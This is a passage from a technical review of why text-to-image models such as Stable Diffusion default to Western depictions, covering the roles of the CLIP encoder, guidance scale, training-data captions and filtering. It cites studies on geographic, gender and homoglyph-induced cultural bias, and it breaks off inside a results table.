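CLIP encodes many pairs of captions similarly even though they call for different pictures. *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models* (2023) found 2,131,440 such pairs among 616,767 captions from MS-COCO, a large set of captioned photographs. These are only about one in 89,000 of the possible pairs, and they differ in all kinds of ways, not just in the places they mention. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, trained networks to reconstruct captions from a single text vector. With CLIP's vectors, the networks had trouble recovering how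 objects relate to each other, which adjective belongs to which object, how many objects there are, and negations. This is compatible with the proof that different prompts get different vectors, because a difference can be too faint for another network to use. Stable Diffusion's denoiser gets more information than those networks did, because it receives a vector for every position in the prompt.

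A denoiser may distinguish two inputs even when their vectors are very similar. *A Hidden Semantic Bottleneck in Conditional Embeddings of Diffusion Transformers* (2026) examined image generators that take one of 1,000 object classes as input instead of text. After training, the vectors for different classes had cosine similarities of up to about 0.99, even though the generator uses those vectors to determine which object to draw. A similarity of 0.99 between "house" and "American house" would therefore not establish that the denoiser treats them alike.

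### How guidance changes the effect

In an idealized account of guidance, a scale of w gives each picture x a weight of

p(x) · [p(x | c) / p(x)]^w

where p(x | c) is the picture's probability with prompt c and p(x) its probability with an empty prompt. Pictures that the prompt makes more likely gain weight, and the others lose it.

Suppose that 60% of the pictures for an empty prompt are Western, compared with 70% for "house", and that w is 3. If all Western pictures count as one group and all others as a second, the weights are

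Western: 0.6 × (0.7 / 0.6)³ ≈ 0.953

Other: 0.4 × (0.3 / 0.4)³ ≈ 0.169

The Western share is 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.169), or about 85%. Guidance raised it from 70% with no contribution from the encoder. We can repeat the calculation for the encoder that merges "house" with "suburban house" to see how the two effects combine.

| Guidance scale | Captions separate | Captions merged | Effect of merging |
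|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no guidance) | 70% | 79% | 9 points |
| 3 | 85% | 96% | 11 points |
| 7.5 | 98% | 99.9% | 2 points |

Guidance at a scale of 3 slightly enlarges the encoder's effect. At the usual 7.5, both shares are so near 100% that the effect almost disappears. A researcher who compared two encoders only at 7.5 could conclude that the encoder hardly matters.

Guidance can also reduce the default. If the empty-prompt share were 80% and the share for "house" still 70%, the formula would give 44% at a scale of 3. The share falls because Western pictures are less likely with "house" than with the empty prompt in this example.

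An experiment on gender fits this prediction. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, generated pictures for 25 occupations, with four wordings each, at low and high guidance. In Stable Diffusion 3, prompts that produced more than 61% women at low guidance produced still more at high guidance, on average, and prompts below that crossing point produced fewer. The crossing point for FLUX.2 was 63%. Under the formula, the crossing point should equal the share of women that an empty prompt produces, and the researchers attribute it to a female lean in the empty prompt's output. When they shifted the empty prompt's text vectors toward "male", the crossing point moved to 52% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 50% for FLUX.2. The encoder can therefore also affect the output by supplying the empty prompt's vectors, which enter the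 calculation for every other prompt. The researchers did not test geography, but they found that race in Stable Diffusion 3 varied with the guidance scale.

Real samplers follow the formula only approximately. In *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly what guidance does in a simplified case, where the pictures for a prompt form several clusters and those for an empty prompt form one broad cloud. Guidance pushed the clusters further from the centre, which exaggerates their distinctive features. It also crowded the samples toward the picture the generator makes when the starting noise is all zeros. The researchers observed both effects in large image generators, though the crowding was limited. If the zero-noise picture for "a house" happened to be an American house, guidance might favour American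 houses for a reason that the formula leaves out. Using artificial clusters, *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) found that a guidance scale of 5 made the clusters too narrow and moved some samples to places where the original data had almost none.

Sampling settings can change how biased the generated pictures are even when there is no text encoder. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) trained generators on class labels instead of text, using data with a known bias. In one dataset, most young faces were women's and most old faces were men's. With weak guidance and few denoising steps, the generated pictures were less biased than the training data, and with strong guidance they were more biased. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of men among pictures of lawyers ranged from 94.9% to 98.7% when only the number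 of steps changed. A comparison of encoders therefore has to keep both the guidance scale and the number of steps fixed.

### A theorem about biased embeddings

*Bias Begets Bias* (Kuchlous, Li and Wang, 2024) appears to contradict the argument that an ideal denoiser is unaffected by the encoder's bias. The paper sets out to prove that biased text vectors lead to biased pictures. Its examples concern gender, but the theorem applies to any attribute, including nationality.

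Let b be a neutral prompt such as "house", and let a + b be the same prompt with an attribute added, such as "American house". They call the embedding e of b ε-close to the attribute a if

‖e(a + b) − e(b)‖ ≤ ε

That is, adding "American" moves the vector by no more than ε. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the resulting pictures differ. It is 0 for two identical distributions and 1 for two with no pictures in common. A generator is balanced if the pictures for "house" are within a TV of 1 − v of the pictures for each country's houses, where v is the minimum share that country should have.

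The theorem has two assumptions. The denoiser's response to the text must be limited, so that moving the text vector by some distance changes the denoiser's output by at most L times that distance. The attributes must also be distinct, so that pictures for "American house" and "Nigerian house" hardly overlap. The proof adds up the differences in output over a denoising process of length T. This bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two sets of pictures, and a standard inequality converts the bound into

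TV("house", "American house") ≤ √T · L · ‖e("house") − e("American house")‖

If the two vectors are within ε / (√T · L) of each other, the right-hand side is at most ε, so the generator draws almost the same pictures for both prompts. Hardly any of the pictures for the other prompt show Nigerian houses, so hardly any of the pictures for "house" do either, and the generator is not balanced.

The theorem is consistent with the earlier argument because it fixes L in advance. A perfect learner can have any L needed to fit the data. If the training pictures for "house" and "American house" differ, the learner reproduces the difference by responding more steeply to a small change in the vectors. Real networks can respond only so steeply, and for them the theorem describes an extreme case of blending. Kuchlous and colleagues call the closeness it needs "an extremely strong requirement".

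The theorem also proves less than its title suggests, because it does not cover relative closeness. Researchers usually call an embedding biased if, for example, "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man". "House" could be closer to "American house" than to "Nigerian house" while both are too far away for the theorem to apply. The assumption of distinct attributes is also doubtful for geography. Brick houses are found in many countries, and *GeoDiv* found that FLUX.1-dev drew chimneys and porches almost regardless of the country in the prompt.

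The paper tests relative closeness by comparing, for 146 professions, the gender lean of CLIP's text vectors with the share of men in Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures. The correlation was mild. Because the generator's training data were also unbalanced, the correlation cannot separate the encoder's effect from the data's. The measurement also depends on CLIP, which sorted the pictures into men and women.

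The researchers then trained a small generator from scratch on a balanced set of 36,000 synthetic pictures, half of men and half of women, divided equally among nurses, philosophers and people with no stated occupation. The generator used w2vNEWS, a set of word vectors with a known gender bias, in place of CLIP. Each picture had several one-word captions, so a picture of a male nurse came with "man", "nurse" and "person". The researchers generated 170 pictures for each prompt, discarded the unclear ones and labelled the rest by hand.

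| Prompt | Similarity to "woman" | Similarity to "man" | Usable pictures | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.441 | 0.255 | 109 | 59.6% |
| Person | 0.547 | 0.534 | 139 | 50.4% |
| Philosopher | 0.176 | 0.290 | 130 | 44.6% |

An ideal denoiser would have drawn 50% women for all three prompts. The deviations follow the word vectors, as blending predicts, since "nurse" lies near "woman" and all the pictures captioned "woman" showed women. With so few pictures, the result for philosophers is within the range of chance, and the result for nurses is borderline. The 15-point gap between the two is stronger evidence, because sampling error alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 2% of the time.

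Kuchlous and colleagues conclude that biased embeddings alone can cause biased pictures. Their experiment is good evidence that this can happen, but they did not train the same generator with unbiased vectors as a control. Female nurses may have been easier to learn, or pictures of them less likely to be removed as unclear. Swapping the vectors for "nurse" and "philosopher" and retraining would test this, because the skew should move with the vectors if they cause it. The experiment is also little guide to the size of any effect in Stable Diffusion, which learned from billions of captions rather than five words.

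### Why the parts are hard to separate afterwards

A trained denoiser has adapted to one particular encoder. In Stable Diffusion 1.x, the text vectors enter the denoiser only through the matrices that turn them into keys and values. Doubling every text vector and halving those matrices would double the distance between "house" and "American house" but leave every picture unchanged. More generally, the opposite change to the matrices can cancel any invertible change to the vectors. Such a change can alter which captions look close together, so the vectors alone do not determine how strongly the generator favours Western houses. Nor does the distance alone determine the theorem's bound, because doubling the distance halves L and the bound depends only on their product.

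A mismatch between the text encoder and the denoiser can cause a bias that neither would cause alone. Suppose that an encoder's vector for "house" leans toward American houses, and that the denoiser has learned from the training pictures to correct for this. If a researcher replaces the encoder with one without this lean, the correction remains and may push the pictures away from American houses.

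Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026), in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs*, report signs of such a mismatch when researchers edit only one part. They compared four methods for reducing gender bias in pictures of occupations, two that change the text encoder's output and two that change the denoiser. All four reduced the imbalance, which suggests that either part can influence it, but all four also sharply increased the number of incoherent pictures, in which the requested occupation was unrecognizable. The researchers' own method, which adjusts the encoder and then recalibrates the denoiser to the new vectors, produced 88% fewer incoherent pictures and improved fairness by 30%. Their explanation is that the denoiser relies on the geometry of its original encoder. The comparison fits that explanation but does not prove it, because the methods differ in more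 than the part they change.

How much the encoder contributes also depends on the type of denoiser. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) removed context from the text vectors by replacing each word's vector with an average of that word's vectors from unrelated sentences where it occupied the same position. A vision-language model compared the resulting pictures with normal ones. For Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2, which have transformer denoisers, it rated the pictures as no worse in at least 65% of cases on most tests. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, which have U-Nets, the figures were 0.2% and 4%.

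Those generators differ in many other ways, so the researchers also gave a transformer and a U-Net the same T5 encoder and tested both on synthetic pictures. Without context, the transformer did no worse in 68% of cases and the U-Net in 26%, so the same encoder mattered more to the U-Net than to the transformer. The encoder could still contribute to the Western default of newer generators, because an averaged vector for "house" would keep any Western bias in how CLIP or T5 represents the word.

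## Looking for the default in the captions and images

The simplest explanation for a Western default is that most training pictures captioned "a house" show Western houses, since a denoiser that learned its data perfectly would reproduce that proportion. Researchers can check this for Stable Diffusion because LAION's captions and image links are public. They would find the training examples whose captions mention a house but no place, then compare the share of Western pictures among them with the share among images generated from the same words.

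To run the test, an investigator collects captions that contain "house", discards those that name a country, city or nationality, and removes pictures that do not show a house. People or a vision-language model then label a sample of the remaining pictures. The same labellers judge the generated pictures, so that the Western shares of both sets have similar errors. The labels should record how Western a picture looks, not just its location, because the denoiser learns from appearance. For example, a photograph of a wedding in Seoul with a white gown still gives the denoiser an example of a white gown.

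### Why captions without a place matter most

People tend to mention a detail when it is unusual and leave it out when it is normal, a habit linguists call markedness. *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of bananas. Where bananas are usually yellow, people mention the colour more often when one is green. Similarly, an American posting a photograph of a house in Ohio for American readers may caption it just "house", while a travel site may caption a similar photograph "house in Ghana".

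If captions name a place less often for Western pictures than for others, the pictures with no place named can be more Western than the collection as a whole. In an invented example, a collection has 700 pictures of Western houses and 300 of other houses. The captions name a place for 30% of the Western pictures and 70% of the others. Western pictures then make up 70% of the collection but 84% of the pictures with no place named.

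| Captions | Western pictures | Other pictures | Western share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a place | 210 | 210 | 50% |
| Name no place | 490 | 90 | 84% |
| All | 700 | 300 | 70% |

An ideal denoiser would match its training data exactly by drawing 84% Western houses for "a house". An investigator would wrongly conclude that the generator had added 14 percentage points if they compared this figure with the whole collection, or 34 if they counted only captions with place names.

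The difference could also go the other way. Estate agents give an address for every house, so if most of the listings in a collection are British and American, the captions with place names could be more Western than those without. The captions without place names therefore need a separate count.

### Geographic profiles of the training sets

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, profiled three collections of English captions: Re-LAION-2B-en (the cleaned English part of LAION-5B), DataComp-1B and Conceptual Captions 12M. They took up to a million captions for each of 20 nouns. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted any place name, a search of the GeoNames database found similar names with their countries, and Gemini then chose a country. On 5,000 captions the researchers had labelled by hand, 91% of the countries Gemini chose were correct, and it found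 93% of those it should have found. A separate classifier removed pictures that did not show the thing named.

The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48% of the captions across the three collections that named a place in an identifiable country. Africa accounted for 3.8% and South America for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, how often a country appeared correlated much more strongly with the size of its economy (0.84) than with its population (0.26). The table gives Re-LAION's figures for several nouns.

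| Noun | Captions naming no place | North America | Europe | Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | 37.1% | 22.0% | 60.8% | 9.9% | 2.8% |
| Road | 41.3% | 27.4% | 42.0% | 17.1% | 4.3% |
| Car | 66.8% | 47.1% | 30.7% | 15.8% | 2.6% |
| Kitchen | 83.0% | 57.2% | 25.8% | 9.9% | 1.7% |
| Wedding dress | 85.9% | 28.3% | 30.7% | 30.4% | 4.2% |
| Average of 20 nouns | 55.1% | 42.8% | 30.8% | 16.7% | 3.7% |

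These shares do not match the default very well. Europe has almost three times North America's share of the house captions, but raters in 27 countries found the neutral pictures of everyday things more American than European. Property listings may explain Europe's lead, since one of the sample captions advertises a house "for sale in Southfields, Rochester". Asia's share of the wedding dress captions is as large as Europe's, so one would not expect the default to be a white gown on a lawn.

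Basu and colleagues did not assign a country to captions that mention no place, and these could greatly change the result. If North America and Europe count as Western, the Western share could be anywhere from 52% to 89% of all the house pictures and from 8% to 94% of all the wedding dress pictures, depending on what the pictures with those captions show.

The obvious remedy is to work out where each picture was taken from the image itself. Basu and colleagues tried this on pictures whose captions named the country. GeoCLIP, a CLIP-inspired program for locating photographs, chose the right continent for 74% of the houses, 50% of the kitchens and 43% of the wedding dresses. An investigator could perhaps correct for the errors on houses, but the accuracy for wedding dresses is too low to be much use. Having people label a few thousand pictures would be slower but more reliable.

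The method of counting also affects which country comes first. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) searched an earlier LAION collection for country names and the matching adjectives. China led with 1.78 million captions, followed by France with 1.71 million, the United States with 1.67 million and India with 1.59 million. This method misses "house in Ohio" and counts "French doors" toward France. Basu and colleagues, who traced cities and states to their countries, found the United States and the United Kingdom at the top. Markedness would produce such a difference if American captions tend to leave out the country's name. But the two studies also covered different captions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

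Girrbach and colleagues trained a classifier to label the perceived race of almost 200 million human figures in LAION-400M. It labelled about 28% of them white, four times as many as the next largest group, and more than half as unclear, so white people were a majority of those it could classify. A researcher could use these labels to compare the people Stable Diffusion draws for "a person" with the people in training images whose captions mention a person but no nationality or ethnic group.

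### Comparing the output with photographs from known places

*DIG In*, by Hall and colleagues, compares generated pictures with photographs whose origin is known, drawn from two datasets, GeoDE and DollarStreet. For GeoDE, residents of Africa, the Americas, Europe, and East, Southeast and West Asia photographed common objects, each of which had to fill at least a quarter of the frame. The researchers used 27 kinds of object from GeoDE, with 180 photographs of each per region. The DollarStreet photographs were taken by professionals and volunteers who sought out poor and remote places. The researchers used about 18,700 of these, covering 95 kinds of object in Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe.

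The researchers tested five systems: Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open and a paid version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, the early OpenAI model GLIDE, and a commercial model that uses CLIP's image vectors. They prompted each with an object's name alone and with a region added, and all but the commercial model with a country added as well. InceptionV3, an image-recognition network, turned every picture into a vector. Around the vector of each real photograph, the researchers drew a sphere that reached as far as its k-th nearest neighbour among the other real photographs, and then calculated

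precision = generated pictures inside at least one sphere / all generated pictures

coverage = spheres containing at least one generated picture / all spheres

Precision measures realism, and coverage measures variety. A generator that drew the same believable car every time would have high precision and low coverage. The Region Indicator applies both measures to all the objects from a region together, and the Object-Region Indicator applies them to each object separately. The Object Consistency Indicator is the 10th percentile of the CLIP similarity between each picture and its object's name, so it reflects the worst matches.

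For prompts without a place, precision and coverage were about the same in every region. This doesn't rule out a Western default, because the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect one. Many of the objects, such as bags, candles and toothbrushes, look much the same around the world, and pooling them can hide differences in the rest. Hall and colleagues also warn that InceptionV3 was trained on ImageNet, which has few pictures from outside the West. Individual objects did show differences. For example, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew stoves mainly as freestanding appliances seen from the front, and left out the portable stoves and flat gas cooktops that appear in GeoDE's photographs from West Asia.

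The gaps were larger when the prompt named a region. Measured against GeoDE, pictures for Africa, West Asia and East Asia had lower precision and coverage than those for Europe and the Americas. Cars in Africa were almost all boxy SUVs in rural or desert scenery, which was rare in the real photographs. Naming a country instead of a region made the pictures more varied in most cases. The results also depended on the reference photographs. Adding "Africa" to the prompt brought the pictures closer to DollarStreet's African photographs, which show more poor households. Naming a region lowered the consistency score in all systems, and some pictures of a "bag" in a named region contained no bag.

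Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored lower than version 1.5 on realism and variety. Hall and colleagues suggest that extra training on images chosen for their visual appeal may have made its images less like ordinary photographs. The two versions also differ in their training data and text encoder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of choosing images this way.

Hall and colleagues then looked for the source of the stereotypes in the training data. They searched about 14.8 million pairs from LAION's English collection and found fewer than 50 captions that contained "car" or "bag" together with "Europe" or "Africa". The matching pictures often showed colourful scenery, as the generated ones did. Bags from Africa included more totes, and bags from Europe looked more luxurious. Fewer of the pictures for Africa than for Europe showed the car or bag mentioned in the caption.

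The search covered about 0.6% of the collection, so the full collection might contain several thousand such captions. Searching for country names would have found more. But every caption found named a continent, so the result is about what the generator could have learned about "car in Africa", not what it draws for "car".

### Amplification that mostly disappears

No comparable study has matched captions and output for place, but one has done so for gender. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, asked whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender imbalance in its data. They chose 62 occupations, generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and sampled 500 LAION pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation. CLIP classified the people as women or men. For each occupation, they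 calculated

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures. If 25% of the engineers in the data and 10% of those in the output are women, the amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points.

The first comparison gave an average of 12.57 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4. But the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5% of the captions did. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics, for example, and 30% of the male ones. Leaving out captions with gender words therefore removed a larger share of the women than of the men in male-dominated jobs, which made the training sample more like the output.

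The captions also differed from the prompts in meaning. The presidents in LAION's captions included the heads of a basketball team and a local business association, whereas the generator drew national leaders, often American ones. To correct for this, Seshadri and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a text encoder unrelated to CLIP, to find the 500 captions closest to each prompt.

| Training captions in the comparison | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
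|---|---|---|
| Random captions with the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Closest to the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Finally, they used the training captions as prompts. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, or 2.05 for captions without gender words. Other researchers, including Mansi and colleagues, still cite the paper as evidence that training amplifies bias, even though it largely explained that effect away.

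The same correction for place would mean removing every caption that names a country, city or nationality and then choosing the captions closest to "a photo of a house". Other words can also reveal a location. Basu and colleagues count "$3285 Two bedroom Apartment for rent" as a caption without a place, although the dollar sign makes some countries much more likely than others. The formula would also need to change, because a 50% baseline makes sense for two genders but not for the Western share. The investigator should instead subtract the training share from the generated share.

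An investigator could also prompt the generator with exact training captions that mention a house but no place. If the share of Western houses then matched the training pictures but rose for the short prompt "a house", the increase would come from how the generator handles a prompt that differs from most of its captions. The text encoder could matter here, because its vectors determine which captions the short prompt resembles. If the share was already higher than in the training pictures with the original captions, guidance or imperfect learning would be a likelier cause, though an encoder that gives different captions similar vectors could contribute. Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot separate CLIP's contribution, since CLIP's training data are private.

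Girrbach and colleagues extended the comparison to more than 2,000 words for social roles. For each word, they measured the share of women in the matching LAION-400M pictures and in Stable Diffusion's output. Words with more women in the data tended to produce more women, and a linear fit accounted for 64% of the variation between words in version 1.1 and 63% in version 1.4. This correlation doesn't rule out amplification, and many words whose training pictures showed mostly women still produced mostly men.

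LAION-400M's captions also predicted the gender bias of a CLIP model trained on that collection, accounting for 57% to 71% of the variation depending on the test pictures. One skewed collection can therefore produce similar biases in an encoder and a denoiser, and a correlation between data and output is not enough to tell which of them passed the bias on. The researchers' results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white. A study of place could also have too few examples.

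### CLIP's part in selecting the data

Basu and colleagues profiled Re-LAION after LAION's CLIP similarity filter, but they did not separate out the images that passed the later selection by CLIP-based aesthetics score. Their shares therefore include any geographic bias from the similarity filter but not from the aesthetics score.

*Who's in and who's out?* measures the effect of the similarity filter on DataComp's CommonPool, a set of 12.8 billion image-text pairs from the web that still contains what the filter would remove. DataComp's standard method keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity. This filter was more likely to keep data related to Western countries than data related to other countries. Some groups that were already scarce in the pool also lost a larger share of their data, which the paper calls exclusion amplification. Stock-photo sites and American and British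 news sites passed at much higher rates than average. The audit did not cover LAION, but LAION also filtered by CLIP similarity, using a fixed threshold instead of a percentage.

Small biases can compound over several selections. Suppose 60% of the house pictures in a crawl are Western, and the filter keeps 12% of those and 8% of the others. The odds of a picture being Western rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × (12/8) = 2.25, which makes the Western share 69%. If an aesthetics selection then keeps Western pictures 1.2 times as often as others, the odds rise to 2.7 and the share to 73%. These rates are invented, and the aesthetics score's geographic bias is unknown.

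The filter could have a stronger effect on captions that name no place or culture. For example, the same photograph of a bride in a red sari might be captioned "wedding" on one site and "Hindu wedding" on another. If CLIP's vector for "wedding" lies close to pictures of white gowns, the pair captioned "wedding" will score lower and may miss the threshold while the other passes. The filter would then remove the pictures that could have made plain "wedding" less Western, and a count of captions that name a culture would not show the loss. This is a conjecture, but researchers could test it on CommonPool by comparing how often the two types of caption pass for similar pictures.

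Filtering captions by language also changes which places the training data covers. In Re-LAION, South America accounts for 26.4% of the Spanish captions with an identifiable place, compared with 1.6% of the English ones. Asia accounts for 70.4% of the Japanese ones. Training on English captions alone leaves out most of this material. Using CLIP as the text encoder encourages that restriction, because a generator built on it can make little use of Spanish or Japanese captions. English-only filtering can affect encoders as well as denoisers. *No Filter* (2024) examines it in the training of contrastive models, which include CLIP, with a focus on cultural and socioeconomic diversity.

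### What "data" means after the selection

In the earlier notation W(e, d), the encoder e and the denoiser's data d are separate choices. In Stable Diffusion, d comes from filtering a raw crawl r with a selection model c, so W(e, c, r) is a better notation for the Western share, and CLIP is both e and c. Replacing the text encoder changes only e, filtering the same crawl differently changes c, and collecting new photographs changes r.

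If the training images whose captions say "house" and name no place were exactly as Western as the generator's houses, the data would seem to explain the default, with little left to attribute to the text encoder. But CLIP could still have caused part of the default by filtering the data. To measure this, an investigator could draw one sample from CommonPool at random and another with the CLIP filter, then have people label which images with such captions look Western. The difference between the two Western shares would measure the filter's effect on these images, and no generator would have to be trained.

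## Probing the text encoder's vectors

An embedding probe checks whether the text encoder places a neutral prompt closer to Western versions of that prompt than to non-Western ones. It generates no images, so a researcher can test thousands of prompts in minutes. It also doesn't require access to CLIP's private training data.

The researcher encodes a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a house", and then the same prompt with each of a list of countries added. The lean of the neutral prompt is a difference between two average cosine similarities:

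lean = mean cos(neutral, Western-tagged) − mean cos(neutral, other-tagged)

In an invented example, the neutral prompt has an average similarity of 0.92 to the versions for the United States, Canada and Germany, and 0.88 to those for Nigeria, India and Vietnam. The lean is 0.04. A Western default in the encoder would produce a positive lean like this one.

No one appears to have published this probe for countries. The closest studies are about gender, but they and some research on country names show which choices can change the answer.

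### Which vectors to compare

Stable Diffusion's denoiser receives a vector for every position in the prompt, but the probe needs one vector per prompt. A researcher can take CLIP's summary vector from the end-of-text marker or average the vectors of all positions. Mansi and colleagues averaged them and found that "nurse" was closer to "female nurse" than to "male nurse".

Averaging the vectors across a prompt works badly when the country name comes at the end. Each position in CLIP's text encoder takes in only itself and the positions before it, so "a photo of a house in Nigeria" and "a photo of a house in Germany" both have the same vectors as the neutral prompt, "a photo of a house", up to and including "house". If the tokenizer keeps every word whole, that is six of the nine positions in each country prompt, counting the start and end markers. The average therefore makes every country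 look close to the neutral prompt. Comparing only the vectors at "house" would show no difference between countries.

Putting the country before the noun solves this, because the vector at "house" in "a photo of a Nigerian house" reflects "Nigerian". The neutral prompt then needs a filler adjective in the same place, since CLIP's vectors also depend on a word's position.

A lean that appears with only one way of combining vectors is weak evidence, because another way can reverse it. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) studied country names in Google's language model BERT, whose tokenizer splits names that are not in its vocabulary, so "Andorra" becomes "And" and "orra". When the researchers averaged the pieces' vectors, split names were more similar to one another than whole names were (0.668 against 0.628). When they used only the first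 piece's vector, split names were less similar (0.589 against 0.625).

The researcher also has to probe the encoder that the generator uses. According to *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025), the image generator SANA uses the language model Gemma-2 as its text encoder and FLUX.2 uses Mistral Small, so results from probing CLIP don't apply to either. SANA adds a fixed instruction to the user's prompt, and the services that Urman and colleagues tested rewrite the prompt. In such cases, the researcher should encode the final text rather than the user's original prompt.

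### Controls for words and frequency

Adding almost any word moves a prompt's vector. *CRCE* (2025) gives a distance of 0.419 between CLIP's vectors for "dog" and "cat", but 0.533 between "dog" and "service dog", even though a service dog is a dog. The distance between "house" and "Nigerian house" may likewise be due more to the presence of an extra word than to that word's meaning.

A random-word control shows how large a lean can arise by chance. The researcher replaces the country names with unrelated words, splits those words into two groups at random, recalculates the lean, and repeats this a thousand times. The lean for countries should lie well outside the range of the random leans. Another control uses a subject that has no nationality. If the lean is 0.04 for houses and 0.03 for "a photo of the moon", then 0.03 of the lean for houses comes from the country names and only 0.01 is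 specific to houses.

How often a country's name appears in the training text also affects its vector. Zhou and colleagues found that in BERT, the rarer the name, the more its vector resembled those of other countries. France's vector had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of 21 other countries, and Haiti's to those of 59. Frequency explained 8% of the variation in average similarity, and 9% when every name appeared in the same sentences. Frequency also had a correlation of 0.82 with a country's GDP. *Frequency-based Distortions in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2021) similarly found the names of North American and European countries more distinct from each other than those of South American or African ones.

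If CLIP has the same property, Western and other countries will differ in the probe for a reason unrelated to houses or weddings. It is unclear whether this would raise or lower the lean. A researcher can reduce the problem by comparing country names that are about equally common. China and France, for example, appeared about equally often in Girrbach and colleagues' count of LAION-400M. If "house" were much closer to "house in France" than to "house in China", frequency would be an unlikely explanation, although the counts in CLIP's private data may differ.

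### Neutral prompts and gender

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) ran a similar probe for gender. They took captions containing "person" or "people" and made a feminine and a masculine version of each by changing only that word. They also used a set of sentences about professions. Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.0 and 2.1 then generated images from the neutral, feminine and masculine versions of each prompt, using the same seed for all three.

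The neutral prompts were closer to the masculine prompts than to the feminine ones in every dataset and all three generators. In one set of 418 captions, Stable Diffusion 1.4's text vectors for the neutral prompts had a similarity of 0.931 to the masculine ones and 0.909 to the feminine ones. The denoiser's final grids and the finished images for neutral prompts were also closer to the masculine versions. Wu and colleagues conclude that gender bias originates in the text embedding.

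The order of the steps doesn't establish this. The encoder runs before the denoiser, so a lean would appear first in the text vectors even if each had learned it separately from its own data. With an ideal denoiser, the lean in the text vectors would not affect the pictures at all.

Zhong, Song and colleagues make a similar claim about video generators in *FAIRT2V* (2026). They used CLIP to encode neutral, male and female prompts for 16 occupations, varying the activity in each prompt ("is working in an office", "is writing a report") so the result didn't depend on one wording. They calculated a common gender direction from the male and female prompts, and scored each occupation by how far its neutral vector pointed along that direction. They also generated 100 videos for each of four occupations. In line with the scores, the CEOs and doctors were mostly men, and the nurses and teachers were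 mostly women.

They call the text encoder the primary source of the bias, but four occupations are too few to support that claim. If a coin toss decided which gender the encoder linked to each occupation, all four would match the videos one time in 16. The occupations also have well-known real-world gender imbalances, so the encoder and the videos would probably match even if each imbalance had a separate origin in the training data.

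Comparing CLIP's text vectors with its vectors for photographs of faces gives more direct evidence of the Western default. Balestri summarizes research by Wolfe and Caliskan, who found that CLIP matches the label "person" more readily to white and male faces, and associates American identity with whiteness. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports that CLIP scored "a photo of a person" above "a photo of a white person" for 51%, 54% and 33% of white faces in three datasets. The paper calls white the default category in CLIP, but in the third dataset the specific label scored higher for about two-thirds of white faces. The case for a default depends on the contrast with Black and Asian faces, for which CLIP favoured the label that named the group.

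### Cultural signals from single letters

*Exploiting Cultural Biases via Homoglyphs in Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2022; published in the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research in 2023) makes the fullest early case that the encoder is a source of cultural content. Homoglyphs are characters that look alike but have different computer codes, such as the Latin "o" and the Greek omicron. The researchers replaced single letters in English prompts with homoglyphs from other scripts. When they used a Greek "A" at the start of "A city in bright sunshine", DALL-E 2 drew Greek architecture, and two of the four pictures looked like Athens. When they replaced the "o" in "A photo of an actress" with a Korean character, it drew women who looked Korean.

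To measure the effect, they generated ten images for each of 30 prompts in Stable Diffusion 1.5, with and without a homoglyph, and calculated how much the homoglyph raised the images' CLIP similarity to a prompt that named the culture. They scored the images with a CLIP model trained on LAION instead of OpenAI's CLIP, which makes the measurement less circular. All five homoglyphs they tested had an effect. The Greek one mainly changed buildings, while the Korean and African ones strongly affected the people in the images.

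To find out whether these associations were already in the encoder, they used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which psychologists' tests of implicit association inspired. For the Greek script, let A be a set of Greek characters, B a set of Latin characters, X words associated with Greece, and Y words associated with the West. The association of a word w is its average similarity to the Greek characters minus its average similarity to the Latin ones:

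s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b), for a in A and b in B

The effect size is

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over all the words

A positive d means that the Greek words are associated with the Greek characters and the Western words with the Latin ones. The p-value is the share of random splits of the words into two groups that would give a result at least as strong. Struppek and colleagues ran the test on Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder and on a multilingual CLIP trained on about a hundred languages.

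| Script | CLIP: d | CLIP: p | Multilingual CLIP: d | Multilingual CLIP: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 1.81 | 0.0003 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Cyrillic | 1.86 | 0.0003 | −0.46 | 0.81 |
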